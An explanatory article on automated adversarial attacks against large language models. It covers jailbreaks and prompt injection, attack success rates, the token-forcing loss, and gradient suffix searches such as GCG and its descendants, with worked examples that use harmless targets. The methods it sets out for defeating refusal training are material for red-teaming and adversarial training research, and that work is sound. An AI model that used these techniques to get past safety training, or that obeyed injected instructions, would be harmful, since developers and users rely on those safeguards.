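# Automated adversarial attacks on large language models, and their use in safety testing and training

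## What an automated attack on a language model is

An automated adversarial attack on a large language model is a computer search for input text that makes the model do something its developers trained it not to do. A person sets the goal, and a program, called the attacker, finds wording that achieves it on the target model. The attacker may be a simple algorithm that swaps pieces of text and keeps what works, or a second language model that writes the attacks. AI companies and academic researchers run these searches to find a model's weaknesses before outsiders do, which is called red teaming, and to produce examples for training the next model to resist attacks.

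A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, often tens of thousands long. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. For example, if "Good" has a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "morning" has 0.4 after "Good", and a full stop has 0.9 after "Good morning", the reply "Good morning." has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

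A model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it receives, even if it is rude, so developers train it further. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two standard methods: instruction tuning, which trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it towards replies that human annotators prefer. Refusal training uses the same methods to make the model decline harmful requests. After this training, a refusal is very likely and a compliant answer very unlikely, though seldom impossible. An attacker looks for text that makes the compliant answer likely again.

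In a chat product, the model reads more than the user's message. The application puts a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) before the message and inserts markers that separate the speakers. The user can't edit either, so an attacker who types into the chat box never controls the last tokens before the reply, which makes the attack harder.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

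A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to give help it has learned to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often conflate the two. This is partly because injections come in two forms. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of a model it trained to attack its own products, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the user types the conflicting instruction, for example by telling a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor. In indirect injection, the instruction is in third-party material, such as a web page or a search result, and an agent (a model that acts through tools like a browser or an email account) reads it while working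 for a user who may never see it.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism: the attacker's text has to override an instruction from the application or the user. This is a cleaner test than asking who the attacker is, since a user is behind both the jailbreak and the direct injection. An input can meet both definitions or only one. For example, tricking a translation tool into writing computer code is an injection, even if the code is harmless. If a user gets forbidden help from a model with no system prompt, that is only a jailbreak, because there was no instruction to override.

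The kind of attack determines what counts as success and what the attacker can change. Jailbreaks usually aim at content that would harm the public, whereas a successful injection tends to harm a particular person by leaking their data or deleting their files. A jailbreaker can send any text, however strange, while someone planting an injection may control only one paragraph of a web page. OpenAI applied that limit in GPT-Red's training by letting the attacker alter only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks rejected anything more.

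### Three levels of access

The ways an attack can search depend on what the attacker can see of the target model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three settings.

At the first level, white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and can compute gradients. A gradient shows, for each number in the input, how fast a chosen output would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. At the second level, the attacker doesn't have the weights but receives output scores, the probabilities the target assigns to possible next tokens. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls this grey-box access, while Nasr and colleagues count it as a form of black-box access. At the third level, the attacker sees only the text of the reply.

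Output scores are very useful to an attacker because they show progress before an attack succeeds. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of the wanted reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand. An attacker who sees only the text gets a refusal both times, but one who also sees the scores can tell that the change helped and keep it.

Outsiders get white-box access only to models whose developers publish the weights. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) notes that many white-box attacks therefore can't be used on proprietary systems. Attackers can instead try transfer, which means optimising an attack on an open model and then trying it on a closed one. The first black-box jailbreaks were mostly handwritten, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) lists role-play, persuasion and disguised intent among the common techniques. A company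 attacking its own model can use any level of access, but OpenAI gave GPT-Red only a limited number of queries to each target, often with token probabilities attached, to imitate a realistic adversary.

### The attack success rate

Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which at least one attempt within the budget succeeds. The judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another model.

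For example, an attack might make five attempts at each of ten test cases. The judge marks six of the fifty attempts as successful, four on one case and one each on two others. Three of the ten cases have at least one success, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 30%, although only 12% of the attempts worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the name is misleading here, because the figure counts goals reached, while most readers think it counts attacks.

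The ASR also depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 392 from a published comparison in which one method had 392 sampled responses per request and the other had one. Readers can learn very little about either the attack or the target from an ASR reported without its number of attempts.

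### The common loop

Nearly all automated attacks repeat four steps: they propose candidates, score them, select the best, and update the search. Nasr and colleagues use this loop to describe methods that otherwise have little in common.

For a harmless example, suppose a railway company's assistant has a system prompt that forbids any mention of fruit, and a tester wants to know whether some input can make its reply begin with "pineapple". The tester's program can read the model's output scores and add five tokens to an ordinary question about trains. It proposes a hundred versions of those tokens, each differing from the current version in one place, and scores each by the probability that the reply opens with "pineapple". The current version gives 0.00001 and the best of the hundred gives 0.00004, so the program selects that one and builds the next hundred from it. Eight rounds in all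 with the same fourfold gain would bring the probability to about 0.66. Real searches seldom improve this steadily, and many stall.

The families of attack differ in how they carry out these steps. Gradient methods use the target's derivatives to decide which candidates to propose. Genetic algorithms keep a population of prompts and mutate the better ones. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model, and the update adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. Nasr and colleagues include human red-teamers in the same scheme, since a person who reads a refusal and rewords the request is repeating the same steps by hand.

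The weakest attackers try again without using the results of earlier attempts. In the GPT-Red paper, Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of using those results. They gave a prompted attacker model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or in sequence, where it could read each result before writing the next attack. The sequential version reached a higher attack success rate (ASR), and its advantage was clearest at large numbers of queries.

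### Why text is harder to attack than images

Researchers first developed adversarial attacks for image classifiers, and these attacks rely mainly on the gradient. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, each of which can go up or down a little. The gradient gives the direction to change every pixel at once to push the classifier toward a wrong label. The attacker makes a small change in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the classifier mislabels a picture that looks unchanged to a person.

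An attacker cannot change a prompt in arbitrarily small steps, because each position must hold one token from a fixed list. The model converts each token into a vector of numbers, and that vector has a gradient, but a step along the gradient usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token. The attacker has to switch to a real token instead, and its vector is often so far away that an estimate based on small changes may be badly off.

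An attack cannot feasibly test every possible string. With 32,000 possible tokens and 20 positions, there are about 10^90 strings, and a machine that had tested a billion a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27. The strings are also discrete, so none lies between two others.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much this weakened the text attacks of early 2023. They first used brute force to find short strings that made GPT-2, a small early model, produce a rare next token, so that every test case had a known solution. They then ran two existing attack algorithms on these cases. The better one solved 11% and the other 3%. With ten times as many tokens available, the figures rose only to 31% and 10%. In the same paper, they attacked open models that accept pictures along with text, and adversarial images produced the chosen toxic output every time. A failed text attack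 was therefore poor evidence that the target was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed against chatbots.

### From HotFlip to adversarial suffixes

The tools for a better attack already existed, though most had been built for other purposes. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that sorted news stories by topic. After one letter in the word "mood" was changed, the classifier moved a story about a South African township from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. Because text is discrete, *HotFlip* computed the gradient once, used it to estimate the effect of every possible letter swap, and made the swap with the best estimate. This took one backward pass through the network instead of a very large number of forward passes.

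In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended the idea from single inputs to whole datasets by searching for a short string that would cause the same error in any text it was added to. Adding three words to the start of film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%. The search required one model's gradients, but the strings often worked on other models too.

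*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) was the next step, and used a similar search to find out what language models know rather than to attack them. The method uses the gradient to shortlist promising tokens, runs the model on each to get its exact score, and keeps the best. The resulting prompts read as nonsense, but with one of them the model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of reviews with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a sensible prompt written by hand.

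In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The method did not use gradients through the target, and the questions were fluent sentences that a real user might have typed rather than nonsense strings. Even without special training for the attacker, half a million generated questions drew more than 18,000 offensive replies.

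Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) confirmed the conjecture by Carlini and colleagues about a month later, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They refined the AutoPrompt search and used it to find an adversarial suffix, a short string of tokens that the attacker appends to a request. The method made Vicuna, an open chatbot, produce the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt. Suffixes optimised on open models also transferred to commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and about 2% on Claude.

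Those targets are long out of date, and gradient methods have not kept the lead they seemed to have in 2023. Nasr and colleagues still found gradient methods unreliable in 2025 and recommended attacks that work directly on text. They also judged that expert humans routinely beat automated methods. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers had on scenarios from a 2025 injection contest. OpenAI was evaluating its own system on one set of scenarios, though the scenarios differed from those GPT-Red had trained on.

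### Attacks for testing and attacks for training

Someone testing a defence may need only one attack that works, even if the search is slow and the result is gibberish. Nasr and colleagues consider a defence not robust if any adaptive version of the loop defeats it. They allow the attacker plenty of computing power because they care more about whether the defence holds than about how much computation it takes to break it.

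A developer who wants to know what will go wrong after release needs to find a wide range of failures triggered by language that people actually use. Perez and colleagues found a trade-off between diversity and difficulty: some of their methods produced diverse test cases, which are useful for coverage, while others produced difficult ones, which are useful for imitating a determined adversary.

Adversarial training also requires a fast attack, since the attacker must supply fresh examples throughout the run while the model changes. To make training fast enough, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a cruder attacker that flipped many letters at once, then tested the trained classifier against the full search. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 69%, so the training helped, but most attacks still worked. They attributed this mainly to the training attacker being weaker than the full search.

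Variety matters even more in training than in testing, because a model trained on one style of attack can learn to recognise that style and remain vulnerable to all others. The attacks must also be legitimate, because a defender learns nothing useful from an attacker that earns its reward by editing parts of the task no outsider could reach. OpenAI wants GPT-Red to produce varied, legitimate attacks and to work on unfamiliar models and settings, since it uses GPT-Red both to generate training prompts and to test the resulting models. A model's good score against the attacker that supplied its training data is weak evidence of how it will do against any other attacker, so the most important measurements use attacks and settings the model did not encounter in training.

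## What the attack optimises

In the railway example, the tester wanted one particular word, so the probability of that word measured success exactly. A tester looking for harmful answers has no such measure, because any request has a huge number of possible harmful answers, differing in wording and length. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal objective as the combined probability of all of them, which would take far too much computation to calculate.

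Gradient methods also have no gradient to follow from a judge's score back to the prompt, because the judge scores the finished reply, and a slight change in the token probabilities usually leaves its wording unchanged. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) points out that harm can only be approximated. Every attack therefore optimises some other number that ought to rise and fall with harm.

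### The token-forcing loss

The most common stand-in is the probability that the target model produces one chosen string. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, gives the standard definition of the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁…tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is everything the model reads before it replies: the system prompt, the markers between speakers, the request and the attacker's own tokens, which are the only part the attacker can change. The chosen string consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and p(tᵢ | x, t₁…tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the target model assigns to the token at position i after reading x and the earlier tokens of the string. Σ denotes the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities over all positions. This sum equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole string, because the logarithm of a product is the sum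 of the logarithms. The minus sign makes the result a positive number that falls as the string becomes more likely and reaches zero when the string is certain.

Suppose the tester wants the railway assistant to begin its reply with "Pineapples taste sweet", and each word is one token. At first the three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of 2.41. The attacker then swaps one token of its suffix, and the probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. The loss falls to 0.79, and the probability of the whole string rises from 9% to about 46%.

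The loss takes little compute to evaluate because the target model doesn't have to generate any text. The program places the chosen string after the prompt and gets the probability of every token in that string in a single pass. An attacker with the weights can also compute the gradient of the loss, while one with only output scores can still use the loss to compare prompts.

In the example, the first token accounts for two-thirds of the original loss. Real searches show a similar imbalance. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the first token was the hardest to force, although the formula gives every position equal weight. They therefore searched first for a suffix that produced only an opening word like "Sure", then continued from that suffix with the full string as the target. On Llama 2, an open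 model from 2023, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) on new requests from 19.5% to 39% with the same number of search steps. Suffixes from the first stage alone seldom led to answers about the request.

### Why an agreeable opening often carries the rest

In a jailbreak, the chosen string is usually the start of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The attacker doesn't need to know the answer, because the target model is expected to supply it after that opening.

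In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explained why this works so often. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the same models before that training, measuring how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin.

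Researchers also forced the openings directly. When Llama 2 without safety training was made to start its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2%. The safety-trained version almost never produced harmful content when it generated its own opening, but it did so in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given the first forty.

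Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Human writers don't produce examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply them either, because a model that already opens with a refusal almost never generates the harmful openings that training would have to penalise. To test this explanation, they trained Llama 2 further on 256 artificial examples of such answers. The success rate with forty forced tokens fell from 57% to 4.5%. The success rate of suffix attacks fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests, so shallow training accounts for much of the weakness but probably not all of it.

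The effect has not disappeared since. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly standard preference training and a staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 for the standard method and 9.0 for the staged one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still carry information about harm deep into an answer. Simple classifiers could detect this information in the model's internal activity, and more clearly as the answer went on, but mainly where the researchers had inserted another copy of the markers that open the model's turn.

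### Where the opening misleads the search

The probability of an opening is the combined probability of all replies that start with it, including those useless to the attacker. The loss is therefore the same whether the railway assistant, after "Sure, here is a poem about pineapples", writes the poem, apologises, stops, or lists the trains to Bristol.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) gives an example of this with Gemma 1.1. The search found a suffix that gave the agreeable opening a probability of more than 60%, which is close to ideal by the search's own measure, but the model finished the reply harmlessly.

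To measure how common such failures were, Zhu and colleagues ran the suffix search 800 times against four open models released in 2023 and 2024, and labelled every reply by hand. Close to 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but for different reasons. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 refused outright in only 4% of cases, but 17% of its replies were incomplete, often no more than the opening itself, and 68% were off-topic, vague or unrealistic. Attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals but more of these other failures, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Most attacks still failed when the researchers wrote the opening into the reply themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, so even a perfect search would have done little better with that target.

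The target opening can also be one that the model rarely uses. Llama 3 tends to begin with "Here" rather than "Sure", and when Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the target, the search reached lower losses and succeeded more often. The loss can also miss successes. Geisler and colleagues saw models refuse in their first sentences and then answer anyway, but optimising for an agreeable opening does not favour such replies.

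Geisler and colleagues call an objective of this kind inconsistent, because a better value doesn't always mean a stronger attack. In safety testing, a failed attack may therefore reflect a badly chosen target string rather than a robust model. Developers also know the usual opening and can train against it.

### Better openings and penalties for refusal

The simplest remedy is to choose the opening more carefully. Zhu and colleagues had models without safety training write many candidate openings, then kept those that the target model was already fairly likely to produce and tended to continue with a full answer. The attack success rate rose from 16% to 70% on Llama 3, and from about 10% to 53% on Gemma 2. A tester needs a model that will write the openings, the ability to start the target's reply, and a judge to score 25 completions of each candidate. The tester can reuse the chosen openings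 in later attacks on the same model and request.

The loss can also include a penalty that grows with the probability of a refusal, an option Zhu and colleagues mention from earlier work. This requires the same access as the ordinary loss, plus a list of the target model's usual refusal phrases. The penalty only addresses refusals, so it would help little with a model like Gemma 2, which seldom refused outright but gave empty answers instead.

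### Scoring the reply itself

A judge can score the finished reply, which is much closer to what the tester cares about. An attacker that uses only this score doesn't need the target model's weights or probabilities, so the method also works on closed products. *All you need to break LLMs* takes this approach. It uses the scores to sort prompts into better and worse ones, and an attacker model learns from both. However, every candidate requires a full reply and a judgement, and a search for high scores will also find replies that the judge wrongly scores highly.

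Geisler and colleagues found a way to combine a judge with a gradient search. Their objective is the average score over the replies the target model might give to x. If the scores are accurate probabilities of harm, this average is the probability of a harmful reply. REINFORCE, an older method from reinforcement learning, estimates its gradient without differentiating the judge:

gradient of E[R(y)] = E[R(y) × gradient of log p(y | x)]

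In this formula, y is a reply sampled from the target model, R(y) is the judge's score, and E is the average over such replies. Only log p(y | x) has to be differentiated, and it is the token-forcing loss with its sign reversed. The attack still forces strings, but they are now the model's own replies, and the judge's score determines how strongly the attack raises or lowers the probability of each one.

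Suppose the railway assistant gives three replies to a request for pineapple facts, and a judge of fruit content scores them 1, 0 and 0.2. Each reply's weight is its score minus the average of the other two scores. The first reply gets a weight of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the second 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and the third 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The attacker then minimises 0.9 L₁ − 0.6 L₂ − 0.3 L₃, where each L is the token-forcing loss of one reply. This makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. In the next round, the assistant produces new replies, which get new weights.

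At the start of an attack on a safety-trained model, almost every reply is a refusal, so the attack has no harmful replies to make more likely. Geisler and colleagues therefore included the usual agreeable opening among the strings, along with a random reply, the model's most likely reply, and a harmful reply if the attack had already produced one. Adding only the random reply to the agreeable opening did not improve the ASR, but the full mixture raised it from 35% to 73% on Llama 3. Against a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, the ASR rose from 2% to 23%.

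In these experiments, the same judge guided the attack and measured its success, so part of the gain may come from that judge's errors. Geisler and colleagues also tried their objective in a second gradient method, with a different judge guiding the search. The gains were smaller on Llama 3 (57% to 69%) and very small on Llama 2 (17% to 22%), but large on Gemma, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on one judge. The method needs white-box access and a judge, and each step takes about four times as much computation as one with a fixed opening.

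### Counting on many samples

REINFORCE is designed to make the average reply more harmful, but an attacker who can send a prompt fifty times needs only one harmful reply. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats sampling as part of the attack. The attacker divides a fixed budget of computation between improving the prompt and sampling replies from the target model, and the most harmful reply determines the result.

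They also designed an objective for this setting that needs no target string. The attack maximises the entropy of the first token, −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of all permitted first tokens. Entropy is high when the probability spreads evenly over many tokens. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.97 and three other words have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. If all four have 0.25, it is 1.39, and three replies in four begin with something other than "Sorry". Because safety training acts mostly on the opening of a reply, some of those replies are likely to continue into an answer. Later tokens keep their normal probabilities, so the text remains coherent. The attacker needs only the first token's probabilities during the search, and a judge afterwards to find the harmful replies.

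Beyer and colleagues compared this objective with the agreeable opening on four small open models. On Llama 3.1, with one reply per request, the entropy objective reached an ASR of 29% and the opening reached 37%. With fifty replies, the entropy objective reached 84% and the opening 79%. But fifty replies to the plain requests, with no suffix, gave 46%, so sampling alone accounts for more than half of either result. The entropy objective did worse than the opening on two of the four models.

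One of the four models was a version of Llama 2 with the deeper safety training that Qi and colleagues had proposed. The entropy objective succeeded on 55% of requests to this model, and Beyer and colleagues suggest that the training had covered too narrow a range of openings. But the ordinary objective, an agreeable opening, succeeded on 52% with repeated sampling, up from 4% with a single reply. Repeated sampling seems to have exposed most of the weakness, whichever objective the attacker used.

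Other measurements by Beyer and colleagues complicate the case for REINFORCE. As suffix attacks on Llama 3.1 progressed, the model refused less often, but its compliant replies did not become more harmful. The researchers had expected this when the attack optimises for an agreeable opening, because that target gives the search no further guidance once the model agrees. They found almost the same pattern with REINFORCE and could not explain it. The judge's score may therefore mainly help the search find more ways to avoid refusals, although it was meant to steer the search towards more harmful content.

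### Why researchers use random strings to compare optimisers

Comparing search algorithms requires separating the quality of the search from the choice of target. An agreeable opening is a poor target for this because it is ordinary language, and an algorithm may do well by exploiting its meaning. In one experiment, *Claudini* instead used targets of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and gave each algorithm a suffix of fifteen tokens and the same amount of computation. A random string has no meaning to exploit and no shorter description, so the final loss should mostly reflect how well the algorithm searches. A suffix can still tell the model to repeat the string, but only one of the AI agents in the project discovered this shortcut.

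Algorithms that the agents developed on random strings also did well in a prompt injection test on a different model. The best one succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best existing method. That test only required making the model print one fixed word, so a low loss and a successful attack were nearly the same thing. In a jailbreak, the algorithm with the lowest loss may still produce only an answer that begins with "Sure" and contains nothing useful.

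## Searching over tokens with gradients

Once a tester has chosen a target string, the attack is a search for the suffix with the lowest loss. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token of the suffix. Testing them all would take as many runs of the target model and improve only one token. A tester with white-box access can use the gradient to pick a few hundred promising changes and test only those.

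### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues named their 2023 algorithm Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The coordinates are the positions in the suffix, and the search is greedy because each round takes the best swap available without planning ahead. GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as twenty exclamation marks, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the target model forwards and backwards once on the request, the suffix and the target string, to get the gradient of the loss at every suffix position.
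2. At each position, use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if any other token took that place, and shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, each of which changes one token at one position.
4. Run the target model on the 512 new suffixes and compute the true loss of each.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and return to step 1.

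The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each round tests 512 of them, or a tenth. GCG adopts the best of those 512 even if it raises the loss, which can help the search escape a local minimum. The best suffix of a run may therefore come well before the last round.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt, its closest predecessor, only in where it tests replacement tokens. AutoPrompt picks one position and runs all its tests there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over every position. On Llama 2, GCG made the model produce 57% of the target strings, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt. The gap was smaller when the suffix only had to make the model attempt the request, with GCG succeeding 56% of the time and AutoPrompt 45%.

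### The estimate behind the shortlist

To estimate the effect of replacing token a with token b, GCG uses a linear approximation based on their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model:

estimated change in loss = (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

Here e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two tokens, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. The e_a term is the same for every replacement at a given position, so GCG can rank the whole vocabulary by e_b · ∇L alone. The formula assumes that the gradient stays constant between e_a and e_b.

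An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that embeddings have two components, x and y, and that the loss at one position is (x − 2)² + (y − 3)². The suffix currently has the word "station" there, with the embedding (1, 1). The loss is 5 and the gradient is (−2, −4). There are two possible replacements:

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | True change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
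| "orchard" | (5, 2) | −12 | +5 | 10 |
| "juice" | (2, 2) | −6 | −4 | 1 |

The estimate ranks "orchard", which doubles the loss, above "juice", which nearly eliminates it. The loss falls at first in the direction of "orchard" but starts to rise again long before reaching it. GCG guards against such errors by computing the true loss before it accepts a swap. However, it can't recover a good token that was left off the shortlist, and it wastes a run of the model on every bad token that was included.

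### What a run costs

Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds of 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations, for one 20-token suffix. A backward pass is usually estimated to take about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the computation in each round. The rest goes into testing candidate swaps, most of which GCG discards.

In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) timed such a run on Llama 2 at 49 minutes with one consumer graphics card. At that rate, a test set of 100 requests would take more than three days. They then looked for inefficiencies, and their experiments now include models released in 2026.

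The main problem was how GCG ranked candidate tokens. Researchers ran it with a one-token suffix and, every ten rounds, compared the estimated order of the 64 shortlisted tokens with their order by true loss. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 means identical and 0 means no agreement, so the order within the shortlist was close to random. The shortlist may still be useful, because the researchers didn't compare its tokens with the thousands that GCG had ruled out.

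GCG is also equally likely to test any token on the shortlist, regardless of its rank. Because GCG doesn't record which suffixes it has tried, about 6% of its tests repeated an earlier one from the same run.

Li and colleagues addressed each problem. They added a penalty to the estimate proportional to the distance between the two embeddings, because the linear approximation is least reliable over long distances. In the example above, a penalty of 3 per unit of distance changes the score of "orchard" from −12 to about +0.4 and the score of "juice" from −6 to −1.8, which puts them in the right order. In the real test, the penalty raised the agreement from 0.044 to 0.285. They also drew candidates according to rank, so the top token on a shortlist of 32 gets about 29% of the draws at its position instead of 3%. Finally, they kept a list of tested suffixes and skipped repeats.

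With 64 candidates per round on Llama 2, these repairs lowered the final loss from 0.350 to 0.268. Plain GCG reached a slightly lower loss, 0.247, but needed 512 candidates per round and took seven times as long. When both algorithms tested 512 candidates, their final losses were almost equal. The repairs therefore save computation but barely improve on the loss that a longer search can reach.

The repairs also depend on each other. Drawing by rank hardly helped until the distance penalty had improved the ranking. Without the list of tested suffixes, the other two repairs made the search much worse than plain GCG, with a loss of 0.563, probably because a search that strongly prefers the top-ranked swaps keeps returning to the same ones.

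Other researchers got a very different result in *Claudini*, which compared published optimisers on random target strings with equal computation. Faster-GCG finished with a higher loss than plain GCG on all five models. The difference may come from the settings, how the researchers reimplemented the method, or the targets, so an improvement measured on one kind of target may not carry over to another.

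### Other repairs to GCG

Several descendants of GCG try to get a better gradient. The gradient can change sharply from round to round, because a new token at one position alters the effect of all the others. The momentum method (MAC) smooths these changes by averaging over time:

mₜ = μ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) gₜ

Here gₜ is the new gradient, mₜ is the running average that replaces it in the ranking, and μ sets how much of the old average to keep. With the usual μ of 0.4, a token with an average score of −2 and a new score of +1 gets an updated average of 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so it remains slightly favoured.

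Another descendant, I-GCG, changes how the gradient passes back through the model. Each layer adds its output to a signal that otherwise passes straight through, so the gradient returns both through the layer's calculations and around them. I-GCG shrinks the part that returns through the calculations. In the random-string comparison, the average loss over five models was 4.43 for GCG, 3.85 for the momentum method and 3.23 for the best version of I-GCG.

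Probe sampling can reduce the computation in each round by using a small draft model to estimate the candidates' losses, so that the target model evaluates fewer of them. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with GPT-2 as the draft model. With 512 candidates, probe sampling cut the time from 49 minutes to 12 but raised the loss from 0.247 to 0.421. Plain GCG with 64 candidates was faster, at 7 minutes, and reached a lower loss of 0.350. In the random-string comparison, probe sampling did slightly better than GCG, with an average loss of 4.10. The reduction in computation seems to depend on how well the draft model's loss estimates match the target model's losses.

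The position of the adversarial tokens also matters. GCG normally puts them after the request, but Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, also optimised them as a prefix, using 100 requests and five open models. The suffix had a higher attack success rate (ASR) on four of the models, with 94% against 71% on Mistral and a slight lead on the other three. On Qwen 2.5, the prefix did better, with 60% against 45%.

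They also tried each finished string at the other end of the request and counted a success if either placement worked. On Vicuna, this raised the ASR of the prefix attack from 83% to 99%. They did not compare this with two attempts in the same place, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. Still, a tester who tries only suffixes can easily underestimate how vulnerable a model like Qwen 2.5 is.

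A variant called AttnGCG rewards suffixes that draw a lot of the model's attention, which is the weight the model gives each earlier token as it writes. This reward may suit suffixes better than prefixes, since Eddoubi and colleagues found that successful prefixes drew less attention than the request itself in most layers.

Temperature sampling adds randomness to help the search escape dead ends. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, used it both to choose replacement tokens and to decide which suffix to keep. The algorithm picks the next suffix from the candidates with probability proportional to exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the difference between a candidate's loss and the lowest loss, and T is the temperature. If T is 0.01 and three candidates have Δ values of 0, 0.01 and 0.05, their chances of selection are about 73%, 27% and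 less than 1%.

The benefit in their tests was small. On Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, the ASR rose from 69% to 74% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. When GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful, the difference was within the margin of error. A higher temperature lowered the ASR by both measures. Tan and colleagues, at the company Hydrox AI, describe the results as preliminary.

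They also ran plain GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and succeeded in 4% of cases, compared with 40% on the small Llama model and 63% on an even smaller Qwen model. They attribute the lower success rate to GPT-OSS-20B's size, since larger models may be harder to optimise against. But the three models also differ in training, and each attack used 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of the standard budget.

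Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with Qwen3.5-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. They scored each reply for harm from 0 to 1. GCG averaged 0.78 without reasoning and 0.31 with it. A version of their own method with a 40-token string scored higher in both modes but also fell, from 0.89 to 0.37. The model has the same weights in both modes, so its size can't explain the drop.

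### Relaxing tokens into mixtures

Continuous relaxation postpones choosing one real token at each position until the end of the search. Until then, each position holds a set of weights over the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. A position with 70% "juice" and 30% "orchard", for example, gives 0.7 × (2, 2) + 0.3 × (5, 2) = (2.9, 2). The weights can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works, as it does for images, and it updates all positions at once. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass, so a search that follows a single suffix can take over a hundred steps with the compute GCG uses for one round.

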